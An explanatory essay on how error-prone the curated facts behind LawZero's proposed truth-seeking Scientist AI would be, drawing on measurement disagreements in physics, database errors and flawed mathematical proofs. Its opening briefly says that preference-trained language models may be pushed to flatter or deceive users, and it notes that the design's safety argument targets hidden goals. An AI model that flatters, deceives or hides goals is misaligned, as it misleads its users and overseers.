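# How stable are the facts a truth-seeking AI model would be trained on?

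## What such a model would be trained on, and what it means for a fact to fail

A truth-seeking predictor is an AI model that takes in a statement and outputs the probability that it is true. Large language models, which power today's chatbots, are instead trained first to continue text and then to give answers that people like. Some AI safety researchers consider this difference very important, because training for truth alone doesn't push a model to flatter or deceive its users. But a truth-seeking predictor needs examples to learn what "true" means, and the people who choose them may rely on claims that are later found to be wrong. Physicists revise measurements, doctors abandon treatments that turn out not to work, and journals retract papers. How often this happens in each field limits how good a set of examples anyone could assemble.

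The most developed proposal of this kind is the Scientist AI of LawZero, a nonprofit research institute in Montreal. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched the institute in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, and it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* had introduced the design in February 2025 as a system "concerned with modeling the world itself, not merely human language". Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) have since given it a mathematical form in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, with exact definitions of what the training data may contain.

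### How raw text becomes training data

The central component of the design is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the probability is 0.05. The Predictor is trained on the same text that companies use for language models, but the text is first converted into a different form. LawZero calls this conversion contextualization.

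The conversion begins by turning text into statements that are either true or false. "Hello!" is neither, for example, so it becomes "Yoshua uttered Hello!" Each statement is then labeled either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are limited to values that somebody measured directly, results that a computer program produced when it ran, and statements with a proof. Everything else is labeled a communication act by default. A communication act records that a named source said something, and where and when it was published, but not whether it is true.

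The default exists because a false claim still yields a true record that someone made it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. He was wrong, but the record that he wrote it stays correct however astronomy changes. They also imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on that text would learn to repeat the sentence, while a model trained on contextualized records would learn only that many people write such things.

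At the next step, the content of the claim becomes a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly and the model must infer. For every record of the form "A wrote x", the training procedure must include "x is true" among the possible explanations for why A wrote it, and the Predictor must assign that explanation a probability. Bengio used flat-Earth claims as an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. One explanation for the claims is that the Earth is flat. Another is that a group of people share a false belief for psychological and cultural reasons. The second fits the rest of the data far better, and the number of people making the claim does not settle which is right.

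Only factual observations state outright how something in the world is, so no number of communication acts can replace them. The model's estimates about disputed claims depend on these observations, which will also be scarce. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the factual form would apply to a "much smaller category of statements". An earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), counts proven theorems as facts but classes tweets, and even claims in scientific papers, as communication acts.

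A false sentence inside a communication act does limited damage, because the data records only that someone said it. A false factual observation is worse, because the mathematics of the design assumes that every recorded fact is true. Bengio and colleagues expect "rare errors" in the sorting, though they don't put a number on "rare", and they recommend data-quality checks and more frequent abstention in response. Their safety argument concerns hidden goals, so it does not rule out answers that are wrong because a training record was wrong. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists one-off honest mistakes like these among the things the argument does not cover.

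### Where the boundary blurs

Measurements, executed code and proofs make a short list, and it looks easy to apply. LawZero's own examples show that it isn't.

Of three statements that LawZero and its researchers offer as factual, only one is close to an instrument reading. "The average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F" is computed from thermometer readings. "Smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" is an inference about causes, which epidemiologists reached by comparing smokers with non-smokers and ruling out other explanations for the difference. "The Earth orbits the Sun", which Bengio and colleagues give as their example of a verified fact, is the conclusion of a theory that fits an enormous body of observations.

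Both statements are about as safe as empirical statements get, but the same reasoning could admit less certain ones. If an inference can count as a fact once the evidence is strong enough, someone has to decide how strong, and the short list doesn't set a threshold. LawZero's own publications treat such inferences differently. LawZero names "scientific laws" beside verified measurements and proofs as sources of factual statements. Bengio and colleagues treat scientific theories, as scientists communicate them, as communication acts, so that the model need not accept the current consensus as ground truth.

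The design uses the same grammatical form for observed facts and for hypotheses whose truth the model must estimate, so LawZero may mean only that one can *ask* the Predictor about smoking and cancer in that form. This charitable reading would justify the smoking example but not the example of the Earth's orbit, which appears under the heading of verified facts.

Medical data raise a different difficulty. Bengio and colleagues say that the training set will include "observations from medical studies" and "replicated experimental measurements". Suppose a trial gives a drug to 200 patients, of whom 120 recover, and a placebo to another 200, of whom 90 recover. The counts are observations, but "the drug works" is a conclusion, so under the strict rule it enters the dataset only as something the trial's investigators wrote. Yet the counts also come from a published paper, and a careless or dishonest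 investigator can get them wrong as easily as the conclusions. One could argue that the only safe record is "the investigators reported 120 recoveries", which would turn nearly all of medicine into testimony. A curator also has to decide how many repetitions make a measurement "replicated" and what counts as getting the same result. The 2026 paper specifies what contextualization must achieve, but it leaves such choices open and supplies no finished algorithm.

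The first working systems may be looser still. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, suggested a "scrappy" early version in which language models would compile a list of largely trusted facts, with a bit of human oversight, keeping to statements that 99.9% of people would accept. Bengio replied that this was "exactly the plan", and added that the mathematical guarantees would probably not apply to such a system. The Logic's article *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* similarly describes the design as resting on "demonstrably true and false statements", and gives humans breathing oxygen as an example of a true one. Near-universal agreement is a convenient filter, but it can let through false statements. In Ptolemy's Alexandria, it would probably have accepted the statement that the Sun goes round the Earth.

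How much of the scientific record matters depends on how strict the curator is. A curator who admits only instrument readings, program outputs and proofs needs to know how often those are wrong. One who also admits replicated findings needs to know how well findings in medicine, biology and the social sciences have held up, and one who takes statements from textbooks must also consider how well past scientific theories have held up. In all these cases, a *curated fact* is a statement that someone has checked and admitted to a training set as true.

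### What can be wrong with a fact

People mean different things when they say that a finding "failed", and the differences matter to anyone labelling statements true or false. To illustrate each meaning, suppose a training set contains the curated fact "A ten-day course of antibiotic A cures 90% of ear infections".

The statement may have been *false from the start*. Perhaps 90% of the patients in the original study got better, but just as many would have without the drug. It may be *right in direction but wrong in size*, if the drug does help but the true cure rate is 70%. Or it may be *true only in some conditions*. The drug might work as stated in adults but do much less for small children, whom the original study left out.

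A statement is *obsolete* if it was correct when recorded but has since become wrong. For example, a drug that once cured 90% of infections may now cure half because bacteria have evolved resistance. Obsolescence is the easiest of these failures to prevent, because adding a date to the statement is enough. The Zagreb temperature is a fact about 2024, so later weather can't make it wrong, though a better reading of the station records could still correct it. A statement about antibiotic A also doesn't become obsolete just because doctors switch to antibiotic B for its lower price, if A works as well as it did before.

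Finally, the journal may have *withdrawn* the paper that supports the statement. Withdrawal is only loosely related to whether the statement is true. A journal may withdraw a paper because the investigators invented their patients, which removes the only evidence for the claim, or because they copied three paragraphs from somebody else, which has no bearing on the result. Journals can also leave a paper with a false conclusion in place for decades.

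How long a fact survives depends heavily on its wording. If the true cure rate is 70%, "Antibiotic A cures 90% of ear infections" is false, but "Antibiotic A cures some ear infections that would not have cleared up otherwise" is still true, even if small children are excluded. A curator can therefore lower the error rate by admitting vaguer statements, but the model will learn less from them. This means two training sets may have different error rates even though they rest on the same science. A single true-or-false label also can't record that the antibiotic works but its stated cure rate is 20 percentage points too high.

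Researchers cannot observe these failures directly in bulk, so they count the events that bring them to light. Three such events recur throughout the evidence. A *reversal* occurs when later and better evidence contradicts an accepted finding or practice. A *failed replication* occurs when a new study of a claim does not find the original result, by some stated criterion. A *retraction* is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper, for error, misconduct or other reasons. None of these corresponds to a single kind of failure. A replication can fail because the original claim was false or exaggerated, because the new study took place under different conditions, or because it was too small or badly run. The number of failed replications is therefore not a direct measure of how many findings are false, and the number of retractions is even less direct.

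### Ten failures, three percentages

Much of the disagreement about how reliable science is comes from people correctly calculating failure rates for different sets of findings. For example, a field might publish 1,000 findings in one year, and other researchers might retest 100 of them over the next ten years. Most of the retests are too small to be conclusive, but 25 have clear results. Of those, 15 confirm the original finding and 10 contradict it.

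| Ten failures out of | Share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 published findings | 1% | findings that researchers have so far shown to be wrong |
| 100 retested findings | 10% | retests that contradicted the original |
| 25 clearly decided findings | 40% | contradictions among retests with a clear answer |

A defender of the field can correctly quote 1% and a critic 40%, because they use different denominators. A curator wants the *base rate*, which is the share of a defined class of findings that turns out wrong, before anything is known about a particular finding. None of the three figures gives this. Here the class is all 1,000 findings, and even if every clear answer is correct, the retests show only that at least 10 are wrong and at least 15 are right. The base rate could in principle be anywhere from 1% to 98.5%.

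To narrow that range, we need to know how researchers chose which findings to retest. If they drew the 100 findings at random, and the 25 that gave clear answers are typical of the rest, then 40% is a fair estimate for the whole field, though a rough one because the sample is so small. If they chose findings that already looked suspicious, 40% is too high, perhaps by a lot. The error rate in a training set also depends on how its findings were chosen. A curator who includes only well-tested findings should expect a lower error rate than the field's average, and how much lower depends on how good the tests were.

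Time matters as much as the denominator. The ten contradictions in the example came to light over ten years, which is the *follow-up time*; someone who had looked after one year might have found none. To compare studies with different follow-up times one needs a rate, and the usual one is the *hazard rate*, the chance per year that a finding still standing is overturned. If the hazard rate is a constant $h$, the share overturned after $t$ years is

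$$1-(1-h)^t.$$

At a hazard rate of 1% a year, 1% of findings have failed after one year, 9.6% after ten and 39.5% after fifty. These percentages are almost the same as before, even though the denominator now stays the same. A percentage is therefore almost meaningless without its follow-up time.

Hazard rates are rarely constant in practice. Researchers may check a surprising result often in its first few years and then leave it alone. A more serious problem is that the hazard rate measures only how quickly people discover errors. A false finding that no one retests has a hazard rate of zero, so it looks as reliable as a true one. A low rate is therefore good evidence that a field's findings are reliable only if people in that field check them often.

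Two questions remain. The first is how many false records a curated set would hold. In a set of a million facts, an error rate of 0.1% means a thousand false records and a rate of 10% means a hundred thousand, and published figures for different fields and kinds of failure vary at least that widely. The second is how far success on the curated set would justify confidence elsewhere, since curated facts come from the parts of the world that people can check. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that there is no ground truth for most of the topics on which one would want predictions, such as what people actually want, psychology, history and society. A predictor might get 99% of held-back measurements and theorems right, but its developers would still need another way to find out whether to trust it as much when it assigns 99% probability to a claim about human intentions.

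## Physical constants and laboratory measurements

Even the strictest curator would include measurements in the training data, and physics is a good field for testing how far to trust them. Physicists measure important quantities repeatedly and publish each result with an estimate of how far off it may be. In a result such as 80 ± 3, the 3 is usually the *standard uncertainty*. If the physicists judged their errors correctly and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the true value lies within 3 of 80 about 68% of the time and within 6 about 95% of the time. Repeated measurements of the same quantity show whether those percentages hold.

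### How often measurements disagree

In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) ran this check on about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, including particle masses, the half-lives of radioactive nuclei and the effects of medical treatments. About a third of the measurements came from interlaboratory comparisons, in which several laboratories measure the same sample or standard without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. Every quantity had at least five independent measurements with clearly stated uncertainties.

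Nobody knows the true values, so the study compared the measurements with one another. It took every possible pair of results for a quantity and divided their difference by their combined uncertainty:

$$z = \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2}}$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two results, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their standard uncertainties. For example, results of 80 ± 3 and 100 ± 4 differ by 20 and have a combined uncertainty of 5, so $z$ is 4. If the uncertainties are right and the errors are normally distributed, $z$ should exceed 2 in 4.6% of pairs and 5 in about six pairs in ten million, but the observed shares are much higher.

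| Field | Quantities | Pairs | $z$ above 2 | $z$ above 3 | $z$ above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 864 | 53,988 | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 1,437 | 66,677 | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Medicine | 310 | 99,433 | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 617 | 965,416 | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| Fundamental constants | 7 | 9,098 | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Normal distribution | – | – | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |

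The percentages are weighted shares of the pairs. Ten measurements of a quantity make 45 pairs and five make only 10, so without weights the most frequently measured quantities would dominate the percentages.

A $z$ above 5 means that at least one of the two stated uncertainties was far too small, but we can't tell which from $z$ alone. Because one bad measurement can disagree with many good ones, the share of bad measurements is lower than the share of pairs that disagree. If one of ten laboratories (10%) is badly wrong and the other nine agree, 9 of the 45 pairs (20%) disagree.

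The two measurements in a pair may be decades apart or nearly simultaneous, so the percentages have no common follow-up time either and can't be turned into hazard rates. The interlaboratory comparisons, where the measurements are nearly simultaneous, have the worst record. Scientific progress between measurements can't explain their disagreements, so the errors must have been there from the start.

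Medicine does about as well as physics in the table because $z$ depends on whether researchers judge their uncertainty correctly, not on how small it is. Two drug trials with wide margins of error can easily agree and still leave the size of the effect unclear. The row for the constants should be interpreted with care because it covers only seven quantities, and 89 of its 320 measurements are of Newton's gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure. Extreme disagreements are less common among the other six.

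### Why large errors are so common

A distribution has *heavy tails* if extreme values are much more common than the normal distribution predicts. Under the normal distribution, a disagreement of more than 10 combined uncertainties is tens of quadrillions of times rarer than one of more than 5. In the particle physics data it is only about six times rarer, and in the interlaboratory data about three times.

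Student's t-distribution fits the data best. It looks like a bell curve in the middle but falls off much more slowly at the sides. Far from the centre, doubling the distance divides the probability of a disagreement at least that large by about $2^\nu$, where $\nu$ is the number of degrees of freedom. The factor is four when $\nu = 2$, and a very large $\nu$ gives the normal distribution. The fitted values of $\nu$ were 1.6 for the interlaboratory comparisons, 2.0 for nuclear physics, 2.8 for particle physics and 3.3 for medicine. Covering 95% of the differences between particle physics results requires allowing for 3.7 times the combined uncertainty, instead of the 1.96 times expected from a normal distribution. For the constants, the figure is 7.2 times.

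Underestimating all uncertainties by the same factor wouldn't explain the heavy tails, because it would only widen the bell curve. Selective publication can't explain them either, because results this extreme are so rare under the normal distribution that journals would have to reject millions of studies for every false one they printed. Old and clumsy experiments aren't the cause, since about 93% of the interlaboratory data were less than 16 years old, and excluding data from before 2000 made little difference in most fields.

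Bailey's own explanation is that physicists' checks miss a few large errors. Physicists repeat a measurement with other instruments, at other times and under other assumptions, and investigate if the results don't match. These checks can only catch an error that changes from one run to the next, and most runs share the same people, equipment and theory. A mathematical version of this explanation reproduces the shape of the observed curve, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

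The failures that were later explained are quite varied. In 1996 a team at Germany's national metrology institute published a value for the gravitational constant that was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one. It took eight years to trace the problem to a plausible but wrong assumption about one electrical component. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a ring that held samples in position slipped slowly over 35 years and distorted several half-life measurements. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram when the true figure was about 31.

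Great care makes large errors rarer. When six leading national laboratories measured physical standards such as length and mass, $\nu$ rose to about 10. At that level, about 0.1% of results should still be off by more than five standard uncertainties. But when the same laboratories did chemical analyses, such as measuring the mercury in salmon, $\nu$ was only about 2. A curator therefore can't judge a result by the laboratory's reputation alone.

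### When laboratories agree on a wrong value

Comparing pairs of measurements reveals an error only if the laboratories disagree. If they all make the same mistake, every pair matches, so the true rate of overconfidence may be higher than the rate in the table. Laboratories made such a shared mistake when measuring the speed of light. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) tells that history in detail.

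| Year | Source of the value | Speed of light (km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 ± 15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 ± 14 |
| 1942 | Birge's recommended value | 299,776 ± 4 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 ± 9 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

The modern value of the speed of light is 299,792.458 km/s, so the results from 1935 to 1941 were about 17 km/s too low. The 1935 team used a rotating mirror and collected almost 3,000 data points over two years, while Anderson and Hüttel converted flickering light into electrical signals. Raymond Birge, a physicist who compiled recommended values of the constants, took the agreement between these different methods as a sign that the number was right. Later values differed from his by about four of his standard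 deviations.

In 1957, Birge looked back at eight results by six investigators using four methods and noticed that they agreed about twice as well as expected from their stated uncertainties, which should have been a warning. He explained that a new precision experiment has many faults at first and gives results far from the accepted value. The investigator finds and corrects faults until the result comes close to the accepted value, and "then he stops!" Any remaining fault that pushes the result towards the accepted value stays in.

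Birge had also helped make the 1935 result look more certain than it was. He divided its data into good and bad observations and derived the ±6 from the good ones. The spread of all the data gives ±13.3, which puts the modern value less than one and a half standard deviations away instead of three.

Engineers and surveyors who needed accurate distances helped correct the official speed of light. During the Second World War, engineers working on Oboe, a British radar system for guiding bombers, found that the official value caused systematic errors in distance. A value of 299,787.6 km/s removed most of them. Carl Aslakson, who was adapting a similar American system for surveying, found that its distances didn't match ground surveys. After checking every other explanation he could think of, he calculated the speed of light from the known distances. At the Army Map Service, Mary Jane Camplair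 had independently analysed the same mismatch, and her correction implied 299,792.3 km/s, almost the same as his result.

Other constants have had the same problem as the speed of light. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986, reprinted 2002), Henrion and Fischhoff examined the history of measurements of several constants. They found that new results often fell more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations from the old result, which should happen about 2% of the time. The recommended values also often jumped outside their earlier ranges, even though their stated uncertainties shrank steadily. The statistician W. J. Youden had complained in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that two laboratories nearly always differed by many times the error that either had estimated. He thought these estimates revealed no more about the true errors than the tidiness of the room did.

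Laboratories can share an error even when nobody looks at the accepted answer. In 1912 Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching drops of oil in air, using a faulty value for the viscosity of air. His result was off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, and the error became known only 15 years later. Any other laboratory that used the same value would have made the same mistake. Sometimes the cause of a shared error stays unknown. Before 1973, six measurements of a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well, but later and more accurate measurements differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations. Henrion and Fischhoff could report no experimental explanation for the difference.

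In Bailey's data, too, physics results published close together agree better than those published many years apart. Physicists call this the bandwagon effect. One remedy is blind analysis, in which they hide the final number from themselves until they have decided how to process the data. This prevents them from ending the analysis when they reach the answer they expect, but it wouldn't have corrected the wrong value for the viscosity of air.

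### A reading, a value and an interval

A curator could turn the 1935 experiment into at least three different statements, and they have aged very differently.

"The experiment gave an average of 299,774 km/s" reports a *reading* and is as true now as it was then. "Light travels at 299,774 km/s" states a *value*, which is off by about 0.006% but still correct when rounded to four significant figures. "The speed of light is between 299,768 and 299,780 km/s" states an *interval* and is false. A predictor that treated the ±6 as the standard deviation of a normally distributed error would have given only about a 0.2% chance to an error at least as large as the real one.

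The interval is the unstable statement, and the table of disagreements tests intervals. Physicists have to judge how wrong an instrument's reading might be from everything they believe could have gone wrong, because the instrument doesn't show this. Under the strict rule of the Scientist AI design, the reading could count as a factual observation, while the interval would be better recorded as a communication act, namely that the laboratory reported an uncertainty of ±6.

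If a curator left out the uncertainty altogether, the model would have no way to distinguish a careful measurement from a rough one. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, argue that assessing uncertainty is crucial to measurement, even when the assessment doesn't produce a number.

A curator could also widen the intervals before admitting them. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019) asks whether physicists should favour safety over precision when they evaluate uncertainties. The international guide on measurement uncertainty rejects large, arbitrary margins for unknown errors, because every part of an uncertainty should have a justification. That rule is reasonable for physicists, who need to see exactly where an uncertainty comes from. A curator's needs are different, and a margin based on how often similar intervals have failed would not be arbitrary. However, the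 model would learn less from wider intervals.

### From the instrument to the database

A curator rarely sees the instrument, so even readings, which seem safe by comparison, can arrive with errors. One person has to write the reading into a paper and another has to copy it from there into a database, and either can make a mistake.

Scientists have closely studied errors in data on thermophysical properties, such as boiling points and densities. *Improvement of Quality in Publication of Experimental Thermophysical Property Data* (Chirico, Frenkel and colleagues, 2013) describes NIST's checks of manuscripts for five journals that publish about 80% of such data. Of nearly 1,000 articles a year, about a third had significant problems, including typing errors, misidentified compounds and poor estimates of uncertainty. NIST checks the articles after peer review but before publication, so peer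 review had missed these problems. Authors can usually fix them in time, so a third is not the error rate of the published record. The situation is generally worse at other journals, according to *Current State of Thermophysical Property Measurements and Reporting in Scientific Publications*, a later report from the same NIST group.

Many of the mistakes are mundane. For example, an author may copy a table to reuse its format and forget to replace the numbers, which makes a whole set of data wrong. When NIST checked papers only after acceptance, a correction could appear up to three years after the original paper, and by then other people had already adopted the wrong values. Stated uncertainties were even less reliable. Chirico and colleagues report that only one of about 600 articles on critical temperatures published between 1940 and 2001 analysed all the contributing sources of error.

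A paper can also contradict itself. *When Literature Data Mislead Artificial Intelligence in Materials Discovery* (2026) examined 83 papers on gel electrolytes, which are used in batteries, and found that the text and figures disagreed in 9 of them (10.8%). In one paper on electrolytes, the text gives a conductivity at 25 °C, but the graph shows that value nearer 30 °C. A curator recording the value has to decide which temperature is correct.

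Copying measurements into a database adds further errors. *ORCHID* (2026) reports an audit of a database of thermodynamic measurements, in which 3 of 110 sampled literature values (2.7%) had a wrong value or state when checked against the printed pages. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 7.7%.

In other cases the number is right but is recorded for the wrong thing. *Ruby* (2026) describes an audit of ChEMBL and BindingDB, two databases of how strongly molecules act on proteins. One patent measured 885 molecules against a protein abbreviated FLAP, and both databases confused the name and listed all 885 results under a different protein, flap endonuclease 1. Of the 1.24 million records the auditors could check, they marked 52,575 (4.2%) for correction and removed another 486,600 (39%). Some of the removed records failed for reasons other than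 error, such as giving only a threshold instead of a measured value, so the 39% isn't an error rate.

Checking that the number appears in the cited paper isn't enough to catch such mistakes. *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model* (2026) gives the example of iron selenide, which becomes superconducting near 8 kelvin in bulk. The database listed 109 kelvin, which is the source's figure for a layer one molecule thick on another material. The database also included accurately copied temperatures that physicists had calculated from theory but nobody had observed.

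Machine learning can help find errors of this kind. In *Graph Convolutional Neural Network Applied to the Prediction of Normal Boiling Point*, Qu, Kearsley and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on NIST's archive of published measurements to predict boiling points from molecular structure. Training the network also exposed errors in the archive. When a recorded boiling point is far from the prediction, the original paper is worth checking, though the molecule may just be unusual. The predictions were off by about 6 kelvin on average, so a 2-kelvin error in a record would probably go unnoticed.

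### How small most revisions are

The accepted values of physical constants usually change little, even when their stated uncertainties are too small. NIST's *The Constants They Are A Changin'* describes recommended values that are adjusted every four years, usually by amounts that matter only to specialists. Even the error shared by measurements of the speed of light was only about one part in 18,000. The definition of the metre has fixed the speed of light since 1983, so its value can no longer change.

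Measurements in physics also improve quickly. In Bailey's data, the uncertainty of particle and nuclear measurements typically halved about every 15 years, and the uncertainty of the constants fell twice as fast. A new nuclear measurement typically had half the uncertainty of the best earlier one. New medical studies were typically less precise than the best earlier study, partly because halving the uncertainty can require almost four times as many patients. A curator who is unsure about a new physics result can therefore often wait for a better measurement to settle it.

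Waiting for better measurements does less to correct mislabelled records, and their errors can be far larger. The 109 kelvin listed for bulk iron selenide was almost 14 times the correct value, and better thermometers would not have corrected it.

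## Mathematical proofs and computed results

Physicists can always improve on a measurement, but no later discovery can change the fact that a valid proof's conclusion follows from the axioms. However, a curator relies on other people's judgment that a proof is valid, and mathematicians have accepted invalid proofs, sometimes for decades.

If a training set is made of statements, a failed proof doesn't necessarily make the data wrong, because the theorem may still be true.

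### Failed proofs and false theorems

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 and P. G. Tait published another in 1880. Each stood for 11 years before anyone noticed its error, as Brent recounts in *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021). Percy Heawood, who found Kempe's mistake, used the sound part of the argument to prove that five colours are enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, using a computer to check 1,834 cases. A curator who recorded the theorem in 1880 would have recorded a true statement without valid evidence for it.

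In other cases the theorem itself is false. Topologists study the properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending. Alexander Grothendieck had suggested that algebraic structures called ∞-groupoids could encode all of these properties, and in 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won a Fields Medal, claimed to prove that a simple "strict" kind of ∞-groupoid was enough. In October 1998 Simpson showed in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids* that strict ∞-groupoids can't encode even the ordinary sphere, because their exact algebraic laws force a certain operation to give zero when it gives a nonzero result on the sphere.

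Simpson had a counterexample but couldn't find the mistake in the original proof, so it was unclear which paper was wrong. Voevodsky recalled in *Univalent Foundations* (2014) that he and Kapranov had considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. He believed the theorem until autumn 2013. Other researchers stopped using the result, but nobody challenged its authors. According to *Semi-strictification of (∞, n)-categories* (2025), mathematicians didn't pinpoint mistakes in the proof until 2019 and 2020.

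For 15 years, two contradictory theorems each had a proof that its author stood by. A curator who accepted every result with a proof would have accepted both, but no consistent assignment of probabilities can treat both as true.

Voevodsky also found a false lemma in a paper he had written in 1992–93. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars, but he noticed the error only in 1999–2000, while lecturing on the paper. A weaker lemma was enough for every application, and he published the correction in 2006. His explanation was that people hardly ever check "a technical argument by a trusted author" in detail if it is difficult and looks like other arguments known to be correct.

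Errors of this kind can spread, because proofs rest on other proofs. Voevodsky warned of "an accumulation of mistakes" in an interview with Quanta Magazine (2015). *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) gives the example of a theorem from 1937 that another mathematician generalised in 1944, before R. H. Bing found a counterexample in 1948.

### How often proofs fail

Nobody has a good estimate of how often proofs are wrong. Ralph Boas, a former executive editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, remarked that they are wrong "half the time", but he wasn't reporting a count.

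*Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports about 2,600 withdrawn articles in the mathematics categories of arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers, often before publication. arXiv holds hundreds of thousands of mathematical papers, so between 0.3% and 1.3% of them have been withdrawn. The follow-up time for each paper ranges from days to decades.

This figure could overestimate or underestimate the error rate. Some authors withdraw a paper because somebody else had already proved the result. Others leave a flawed paper in place because they post a corrected version or never learn of the mistake. The decision is almost always theirs. According to *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017), moderators force a retraction or correction in fewer than 0.1% of submissions. Authors' explanations for withdrawals are also often too vague to classify. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning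 LLMs* (2025) started from a large collection of withdrawn papers in all fields and kept only 1,225 cases with a clearly stated error that a reader could detect from the manuscript.

Another approach is to search papers for errors directly. Rivin (2025) used an AI system to do this in *From Euler to Today* and got much higher error rates.

| Field | Papers | Papers flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
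| History and overview | 403 | 55 | 13.6% |
| Dynamical systems | 20,666 | 2,347 | 11.4% |
| Numerical analysis | 23,761 | 2,271 | 9.6% |
| Category theory | 3,720 | 228 | 6.1% |
| Geometric topology | 446 | 16 | 3.6% |

These numbers are weak evidence. Rivin doesn't report what share of the flags a mathematician confirmed, and gives the error rate in category theory as both 0% and 6.1%. AI systems at the time also raised many false alarms. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 83 papers with 91 known errors, 37 of them in equations or proofs. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Rivin used newer models, which may have been more accurate, but doesn't report their accuracy.

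Counts of known errors have the opposite weakness, because many errors go unnoticed or unreported. Brent found significant errors in one of his own papers 21 years after publication, even though other work had cited it several times. Readers who find a mistake may choose not to report it. *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing* (2012) complains that mathematicians treat people who report errors as outcasts attacking the reputation of authors and journals.

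All these figures concern flawed papers. The share of published theorems that are false must be lower, since many flawed proofs have true conclusions, but none of these sources shows how much lower.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Voevodsky responded to his own mistakes by doing his mathematics with a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs step by step. Lean is a popular one. A user first writes the definitions and the statement in Lean's formal language. A person or an AI model then supplies a proof, which Lean expands into a chain of elementary logical steps. A small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of rules. The kernel should reject any step that doesn't follow, even if the tools that search for the proof are full of bugs or the AI model is guessing.

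A proof that passes a proof checker shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided the checker's kernel works correctly. The invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic's model Claude settled in December 2026, illustrates what remains to be checked.

The invariant subspace problem asks whether a linear transformation must always map some smaller part of a space into itself. In a finite-dimensional complex space of at least two dimensions it must, because every such transformation has an eigenvector and maps the line through that vector into itself, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains. The open question concerned infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, which have a notion of length and angle. Claude constructed a bounded linear transformation on such a space that maps no closed subspace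 into itself except the zero point and the whole space.

The most obvious risk is that the formal statement differs from what its author meant. Here the subspace must be closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. Without this condition, the answer is reversed. For any nonzero point $x$ and transformation $T$, the finite combinations of $x$, $Tx$, $T^2x$ and so on form a subspace that $T$ maps into itself and that is too small to fill the space. So every transformation has an invariant subspace if the subspace doesn't have to be closed. Someone who claimed the opposite of Claude's result and forgot the word "closed" could write a proof that Lean would accept but that didn't address the real problem. Lean's conventions can also mislead people. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean if the numbers are natural numbers.

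*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) tested for such a mismatch by unfolding the definitions in Claude's statement. The statement does concern Hilbert spaces, not just the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians published counterexamples in the 1980s. When the auditors deleted the condition "closed", the proof no longer passed.

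A proof can also *depend on an extra axiom*. Any user can add one, and if it contradicts the others, every statement becomes provable. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", for steps a user wants to skip. Extra axioms and placeholders are easy to detect because Lean can list everything a proof depends on. The auditors traced 55,855 definitions and results that Claude's theorem depends on and found no placeholders and only Lean's three standard axioms.

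Finally, *the kernel may have a bug* and accept an invalid step. The usual protection is to run the proof through other checkers. Claude's proof passed three, written in C++, Rust and Lean. The auditors also gave the Rust checker a version of the proof without the axiom of choice, which the proof relies on, and the checker correctly rejected it. A flaw in Lean's logic or its library of definitions could still affect all three.

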